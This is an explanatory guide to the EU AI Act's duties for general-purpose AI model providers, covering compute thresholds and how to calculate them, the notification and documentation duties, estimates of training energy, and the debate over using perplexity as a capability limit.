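# The EU AI Act and Other AI Laws: What They Require of Model Developers and Chip Makers, and How to Comply

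## How the AI Act divides duties among companies

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide.

The Act assigns duties according to a company's role. A firm that trains a large language model has one set of duties, a firm that builds a recruitment tool on that model has another, and an employer that uses the tool has a third. The firm that made the processors has hardly any. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendment postponed the rules for recruitment tools and other sensitive uses but left model developers' duties almost unchanged.

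Other governments regulate the same companies differently. California and New York have passed laws covering developers of the most capable models. China and South Korea have national AI rules, and the United States and China both control trade in AI chips.

### Models, systems and chips

An AI model consists of an architecture and a very large set of numbers learned in training, called model weights. Together they turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is the product that people use. It contains one or more models and other parts, such as a user interface. *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the two should be clearly distinguished to provide legal certainty. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission quotes the recital's statement that models are essential components of systems but "do not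 constitute AI systems on their own". The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out actions as well as produce text. The Commission treats a typical agent as an AI system with a general-purpose AI model inside it.

The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the legal definitions. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input what to produce, such as a forecast, text, an image, advice or a decision. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently and can be built into many kinds of product. That definition has no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test based on both the amount of computation used in training and the ability to generate language,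 or images or video from text. The test can wrongly include or exclude a model. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computation was used to train it.

A chip by itself is neither a model nor a system. It has no learned weights, so it cannot display generality, and it infers nothing from an input until someone loads a trained model. A chip maker can still come under the Act in other ways. If it releases a general-purpose AI model, it is the provider of that model. Article 25, as amended, also requires anyone who supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical help the provider will receive. The article does not mention hardware, but "components" could include chips. Otherwise, the EU law that applies to chip makers is mainly cybersecurity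 legislation.

### Who counts as a provider

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider. A model's provider is the person, company or public body that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if company A commissions a model from company B and then markets it, A is the provider. A is also the provider if it uploads its own model to an online repository that company C hosts. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, although the Commission assesses each case individually. An employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on sale is not a provider and has no duty to check whether the model complies.

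"Placing on the market" means the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Payment isn't required, so a free download can count. A company can also supply a model through an interface that lets other software call it, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own servers, or a chatbot or phone app with the model inside.

The Commission also considers a company to have placed a model on the market if it runs the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose AI model and used it to process loan applications could therefore be a provider without ever releasing the model. It is less clear whether a developer that keeps a model purely for its own research is a provider. The legal definition of a general-purpose AI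 model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but the Commission has said that internal use counts "at least" in the two situations above, which doesn't rule out others.

These duties apply wherever the company is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it places a model on the EU market. The representative is a person or company in the EU that accepts a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations on its behalf.

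A developer can even become a provider without having any European customers. Suppose a Canadian developer licenses a model to a Brazilian firm, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. In the European Commission's reading, the model enters the EU market with the product, and the Canadian developer is its provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the Brazilian firm becomes the provider and is responsible for a model it did not train. A firm that builds on someone else's model should therefore check the licence for such a clause before selling in the EU.

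Companies that modify an existing model raise a similar difficulty. The Commission regards them as providers of a new model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or risk. Its indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Their duties then cover only the modification, unless the original model had systemic risk. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, still considers this threshold a grey area and suggests criteria such as how far the model's behaviour has changed. Such criteria would track risk more closely than the amount of computation, but would be much harder for a small firm to apply to itself.

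### Rules for systems and rules for models

For AI systems, the Act grades duties by use. The European Commission distinguishes four levels:

- Nine practices are illegal, among them social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in schools.
- High-risk AI systems are legal, but only if they meet detailed requirements.
- Certain other systems carry transparency duties. A chatbot has to disclose that it is not a person, for example.
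- All remaining systems have no duties under these rules. When the Commission prepared its proposal it put their share at 85%, an estimate older than the present wave of generative AI products.

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that it serves a specific use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The system must match a listed use, not just operate in one of these areas. The second is that it is a product that other EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside assessment. Under the AI Omnibus, software that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

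The provider of a high-risk AI system must manage its risks, govern the quality of its data, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the requirements, and then attach the CE marking found on other regulated goods. The company that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning competent staff to oversee the system.

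The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply only to providers and do not depend on how a model is used, since nobody can list in advance what such a model will do. The rules have two tiers. Every provider must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Unless their model has systemic risk, providers of free and open-source models need not write the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint an authorised representative, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training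 summary.

Both sets of rules apply to most real products. In the recruitment example, the model's developer has the duties that apply to models, the firm that built the tool is the provider of a high-risk AI system, and the employer is its deployer. To assess its tool, the provider needs information about the model that only the developer has, and Teichmann notes that this arrangement depends heavily on the quality of the developer's documentation. The amended Article 25 gives the provider some leverage by requiring a written agreement on information and technical access. Its exemption for open-source suppliers expressly excludes general-purpose AI models, so the developer of an open model appears to owe this help even when it is exempt from the ordinary documentation duties.

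A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model has to follow both the rules for models and the rules for systems, but it deals with a single supervisor. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces the model duties. National authorities supervise most systems, but under the AI Omnibus the AI Office exclusively supervises those whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. Exceptions include regulated products and systems that police or border authorities provide.

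### Which texts bind and which only help

Only the Act, as amended, creates these duties, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. Providers also use three kinds of supporting text, which differ in legal weight.

The European Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, but they explain how the Commission interprets the Act, and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on that interpretation. A provider may disagree with the one-third indicator for modified models, for example, but it should expect to defend its view in court.

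The Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission has assessed it as adequate for demonstrating compliance with the model duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all model providers, and its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. If a provider signs, the Commission will focus on whether it follows the Code, and may treat its commitments as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that chapter. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The AI Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity across the EU.

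Harmonised standards are also voluntary, but they carry more legal weight than the Code. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming it meets the duties the standard covers. The Code gives no such presumption, and the Commission regards it as a temporary tool until standards for models exist. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each text against the Act. The presumption applies once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal.

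CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286, on quality management, as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists 12 July 2026 as its adoption date and 14 October as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard. The standard is for organisations that provide AI systems. For the duties on general-purpose AI models, following the Code is still the easiest way to show compliance.

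### What applies when

Late standards are also the main reason the timetable changed. In the preamble to the AI Omnibus, EU lawmakers said that missing standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

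| Date | What applies | Change made by the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions; first eight prohibitions; staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | Literacy duty softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce the model duties; transparency duties for new AI systems | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | New rule |
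| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of output from generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Four months later |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | None |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems (Annex III) | 16 months later |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 12 months later |

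A high-risk AI system that reaches the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Cooley, a law firm, reads this as applying to a whole type and model, so a company may keep selling new units of an unchanged design. On that reading, a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

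The grace period for general-purpose AI models can also cover versions released after 2 August 2025, because the European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run, the first and longest phase of training, as one model. If the first version was on the market before that date, a version that the company launches under a new name in late 2026 may still have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a new version qualifies, because the answer may depend on training details that the provider has not published.

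## Measuring training compute to find out which rules apply

A company that trains a model, or modifies someone else's, needs to estimate the training compute to know which of the Act's duties apply. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to create the model. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a guide for whether a model counts as general-purpose AI. The presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 FLOP, and some American laws set their threshold at 10^26.

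### A guide at 10^23 and a presumption at 10^25

The lower figure is based on the Act's preamble, which says that models with at least a billion parameters (essentially the weights), trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so the European Commission could use it in place of those two measurements. It estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly this size at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. To count as general, a model above 10^23 FLOP must normally also pass the test of what it can generate, where language includes speech and code.

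Parameter count and training compute match only loosely. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the number in the preamble, but its training compute is below 10^23. Its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while the developers of two smaller models on the list used 36 trillion. A provider whose model is near the line should therefore look at how many different tasks it performs well. In July 2025 the technology news site The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be.

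The higher figure is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are harder to measure. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission reads this as a standard that rises as the best models improve, but the threshold above which a model is presumed to have these capabilities stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it.

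### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. In practice, providers learn this before the model passes the threshold. Companies reserve chips long before they train a large model, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin then, before there is a model to evaluate. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring the total throughout development, because later training can push it over the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it reached that figure.

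The provider can use the same notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, and the provider should support it with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is not finished. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques. It also considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25. Safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, do not count as grounds for this exception. They may reduce a risk, but the Commission regards them as a way to fulfil the provider's duties.

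A provider that contests the presumption must still meet the duties while the Commission decides, so it should plan its evaluations and security as if it will not get an exemption. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or turn out to be wrong. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to see the file and respond.

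Staying below 10^25 does not guarantee the lighter regime either. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The stricter duties then begin when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons. If a provider should have notified the Commission but didn't, the duties apply instead from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission can fine the provider.

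### What counts towards the total

For the 10^23 guide, a developer counts only the computation that directly updated the model's parameters. For the 10^25 presumption, it counts the cumulative total, which the European Commission interprets as all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Use of computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
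| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merged or used as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Experiments that improved the model only through what staff learned from them | No |
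| Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100. It also needs to keep records by purpose as well as by machine, because the same chips may generate training data one day and run safety evaluations the next. Of the two, only generating the training data counts toward the total.

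### Two ways to calculate it

A provider may use any method that it believes to be accurate within 30% of the figure it reports, as long as it documents its assumptions. If the estimate is 8 × 10^24 operations, the true value could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, so a provider in that range cannot assume that it is below the threshold. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic to make chips run faster does not reduce the count.

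The European Commission describes two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

**C = N × L × H × U**

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

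The second starts from the model:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The approximation is for large dense language models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so using the full number for P would overestimate the compute.

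Suppose a developer trains a model with 190 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 8,192 chips for 60 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it. Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds, so the two calculations are:

- Hardware: 8,192 × 5,184,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP
- Model: 6 × (190 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Both results are above 10^25, and would still be if they were 30% too high. The run would cross the threshold on its 36th day, but the developer could do this calculation before training starts and would have to notify the Commission then.

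The two methods are prone to different errors. Utilisation is often the least certain input in the hardware formula. If the chips achieved only 20% of their peak, the same run would come to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the threshold. Chip time can also include evaluations and other work that does not count. The model formula excludes that work, but it misses the generation of synthetic data. Generating text takes only the forward calculation, about 2 operations per parameter and token. If the example model wrote a trillion tokens of practice answers for its own later training, that would add 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 2%. Reinforcement learning can add far more, since the model may produce many attempts at each problem. A developer that gets very different answers from the two methods has probably left something out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) suggests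 that authorities compare the two results as one check on a declared figure, although outsiders would first need trustworthy data from the chips.

### When a company modifies someone else's model

The same arithmetic shows whether a company that modifies a model has passed the one-third mark and become a provider. The European Commission chose a relative figure because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. A fixed number would have been stricter for companies that modify large models.

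For the example model, a third is about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that updates all its parameters would reach this after training on 5 trillion tokens, or after 20 days on the original 8,192 chips. Ordinary customisation uses far less. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens of a firm's own documents would use about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

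If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, one of two fallback values applies:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose AI model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The lower fallback can be very restrictive. If the original model was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that knows this may use up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP on its modification, but one that doesn't must stop at a sixtieth of that amount. The numbers of parameters and training tokens are worth looking for, because developers of open models often publish them and the second formula then gives the original model's training compute in one line.

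A company whose modification of a model with systemic risk crosses the threshold takes on all the duties for such models, including notification. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks, so the company that made it has to assess them. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service, it may be unclear which of the two has modified it. The Commission decides case by case and considers who controls the weights.

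The rule appears to leave a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2 × 10^24 more, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the second company would not normally count as a provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute, and the first is not responsible for what others do to its model. Neither would then have to notify the Commission. The Commission could still find that the modification had significantly changed the model's capabilities, since the one-third figure is only an indicator, but it would first have to discover the case.

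### How capability escapes the threshold

Regulators use compute because it is available early, whereas safety tests need a finished or nearly finished model. Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, point out that a developer can estimate compute before training, that outsiders can in principle check it, and that it correlates with both capability and cost. They still consider it the best proxy available before deployment, although they find that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* had warned of the same problem in February 2025, naming more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine a compute threshold.

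Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model acquires some of the larger model's ability, but under the Commission's guidelines its developer doesn't have to count the computation used to train the larger model. Suppose the larger model has a trillion parameters and took 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer includes those tokens in the 10 trillion used to train a model with 30 billion parameters, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's total is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold. When a provider distils its own model, the Commission may treat the small version as part of the larger model's life cycle, subject to the same duties. That wouldn't apply to a different company that bought access to the larger model's outputs. If the outputs were already public, that company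 wouldn't have to count the computation used to generate them either.

If a developer starts from existing weights or merges the weights of several models, the compute used to train those models counts toward the total. Otherwise, developers could avoid a threshold by building on existing models. The compute used to train a reward model does not count, even though reinforcement learning depends on that model's scores.

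A developer can also get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question. "Reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 do this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps. This inference-time computation doesn't count toward training compute unless the developer trains a model on the results. The same model can therefore be much more capable for a user who pays for more computation, with no change in its training compute. For this reason, Epoch AI, which estimates undisclosed training compute from models' benchmark scores, decided not to use that method for reasoning models.

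The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also keeps falling as training methods improve. Epoch AI tested its method of estimating training compute from a model's scores on models whose compute was already known. Two Chinese models scored as if they had used more compute than they had. DeepSeek-v2 used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model that had used 4.6 × 10^24. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so neither case proves much alone, but both are what one would expect if developers were learning to reach the same capability with less compute.

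These gaps do not all need the same fix. A lower threshold would catch more efficient models along with many harmless ones, and it would soon be out of date again. Erben and colleagues advise against using a compute threshold to track a fixed level of capability. They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and adjust it as the frontier moves. Strong models trained with little compute would then need to be designated individually, which takes staff and evidence for each model.

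### How many models are above 10^25, and will the figure change?

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The most detailed independent count is by Epoch AI, which identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it believes are below that threshold but could not rule out. Its list stops in mid-2025, so today's number must be higher. It counts versions built on the same base model as one, which is close to the Commission's approach.

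The count is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision and describes 10 as speculative, mostly because developers published too little. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Providers, by contrast, must estimate their own compute to within 30%. An outsider is unlikely to notice if a company near the threshold fails to submit a required notification.

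The frontier had already moved far by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, at the upper end of the list, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 27 times the total in the worked example above. A developer that trains the example model now would still have to notify the Commission, but it could reasonably argue that its model is not among the most advanced. If many companies are in this position, the Commission will spend much of its time on exemptions.

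*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

EU lawmakers foresaw this, and *Article 51* directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and to add other benchmarks and indicators. It can do this by delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also support a revision, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission planned to brief member states in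 September 2025, and in October its research centre published six studies on how to classify models, including the one by Erben and colleagues.

Little has happened since. The Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its internal priorities for 2026 but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This is awkward because, with a higher threshold, the Commission would depend more on those criteria to catch efficient models. In April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. Developers should plan with the present threshold.

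### Perplexity as another yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that depends on how well training worked and not on how much computation it took. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The calculation uses the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

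**loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss**

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the i-th token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

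Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The essay calls on developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each further step, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

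Compared with FLOP, perplexity has the advantage that more efficient training shows up in the result. One reaction that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers it to raw compute for exactly this reason. But it is blind to everything that happens after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, is also the lead author of the 2020 paper that the Commission cites for its formula of 6 × parameters × tokens. The reply calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but objects to using loss alone as the basis for a limit. The Japanese site oaoage collected some of the figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's internal index of capability, in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

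| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 is well behind o3 despite having the lowest loss of the four models. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which the EU's FLOP total includes, so FLOP is a better measure than loss in this respect. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, and that they could change the measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test.

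In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the estimate applies to them, particularly if a cap left later training and inference as the only ways to improve.

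Comparing companies is also difficult. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, and each short token is easier to predict, so its models look better per token than they should. Davidmanheim (2026) raised this problem on the day the proposal appeared, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Measuring per character would correct for the difference in tokens, but each company also tests on its own private code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. A shared test text would solve that problem, but only until the text leaked into a company's training data.

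Kaplan would combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief notes that the reply also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay mentions. All these proposals concern limits that developers would agree on among themselves. The Commission could add perplexity to its indicators under Article 51, but it would still need a figure for the notification that comes before training. At that stage, a provider knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long, but it can only forecast its model's loss.

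## Documenting the model, its training data and its energy use

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, whether or not its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties: technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Most of this information comes from records that engineers can easily keep during development but may struggle to reconstruct later.

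| Document | Who sees it | How long the provider keeps it | Records that supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Under the Code of Practice, all versions until 10 years after the model reaches the market | Run logs, dataset inventory, power readings, evaluation results |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | As above | Release records, dataset inventory |
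| Copyright policy | No duty to publish; the Commission encourages a public summary | No period in Article 53 | Crawler logs, saved opt-out files, complaints |
| Public summary of training content | Everyone | No fixed period, but each version links to earlier ones | Dataset inventory, crawler logs, licences |

A run log shows which chips a training job used and for how long. A dataset inventory lists each dataset with its origin, licence, size and date. Crawler logs record which web pages the developer's software requested, and when.

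### One form for the authorities and for customers

Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum content of the technical documentation, and *Annex XII* (European Commission) lists the minimum information that goes to companies building on the model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) combines the two lists in a single Model Documentation Form. The form is fairly short, with a recommended length of 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process.

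The form gives different readers different levels of detail. For the model in the worked example above, with 190 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and 8,192 chips running for 60 days, the entries would be:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.9 × 10^11 | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Size of training data | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Not included |
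| Training time | 60 days, or 5 × 10^5 chip-days | 1 to 3 months | Not included |
| Training compute | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Not included |
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not included |

When the AI Office requests information, it must give the legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities send their requests through the AI Office. Companies that build on the model receive their part of the form without having to ask. If they need more information to understand the model or to comply with the Act, a provider that has signed the Code must normally supply it within 14 days, subject to trade secret protection.

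Some of what these companies need is missing from their part of the form. The firm that builds a recruitment tool must manage the quality of its data, but only the authorities' part of the form covers what the developer did to detect bias in the training data. The firm would have to request that information separately or secure it in the written agreement that Article 25 requires. Annex XII also lists the number of parameters, but the form gives customers only a range.

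Article 53 requires evaluation results in the technical documentation, but the form has no field for them, so a provider should file them with the form. Signatories must also protect the records from unintended changes. One way is to save a read-only copy of the run logs and dataset inventory at each release, along with a cryptographic hash of the model weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The form already has a field for this hash, which providers that distribute the weights fill in if a hash is available.

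### Estimating the energy used in training

The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires providers to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computational resources used. On the Code's form, the provider reports training energy in megawatt-hours (MWh) and describes the method used. If a cloud or hardware company withholds critical data, the provider can enter "N/A", but should state what kind of information it lacks.

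For the period after release, the provider reports computation on the form instead of energy, because energy use then depends on more than the model. The provider chooses a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. At about 2 operations per parameter per token, the example model would need 3.8 × 10^16 FLOP for this task.

Neither the annex nor the form defines where "training" begins and ends for the energy figure. A provider could count only the chips, or also the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. It could include or leave out failed runs, early experiments and the generation of synthetic data. Article 53 allows the Commission to set a common method by delegated act. Without one, the provider chooses a boundary and describes it. A reasonable choice is to include the whole data centre and cover the same work as the compute figure, so the authorities can compare the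 two numbers.

The training run in the example can be estimated with this formula:

**E = S × P × t × (1 + n) × PUE**

S is the number of servers, P the average power of one server, t the time in hours, and n the extra share for network and storage. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions, which a provider should replace with its own measurements:

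- Each server holds eight chips, so the run needs 1,024 servers. They all run for the full 60 days, or 1,440 hours.
- A server draws 10 kilowatts (kW) at full load and averages 80% of that, or 8 kW.
- Each chip draws 700 watts at full load and also averages 80%, or 560 watts. The rest of the server's power goes to processors, memory, fans and losses in the power supply.
- Network and storage add 5%.
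- The PUE is 1.2, so cooling and electrical losses add another 20%.

| Boundary | Average power | Energy over 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 4.6 MW | 6,600 MWh |
| Whole servers | 8.2 MW | 11,800 MWh |
| Servers, network and storage | 8.6 MW | 12,400 MWh |
| Whole data centre, including cooling | 10.3 MW | 14,900 MWh |

With the widest boundary, the provider would report 1.5 × 10^4 MWh. Another company could do an identical run, count only the chips' energy and report less than half as much. The total also depends on the assumed server power and PUE, falling to about 11,000 MWh with servers averaging 6.5 kW and a PUE of 1.1, and rising to about 22,000 MWh with 9.5 kW and a PUE of 1.5. An unmetered estimate is therefore not precise enough to justify two significant figures.

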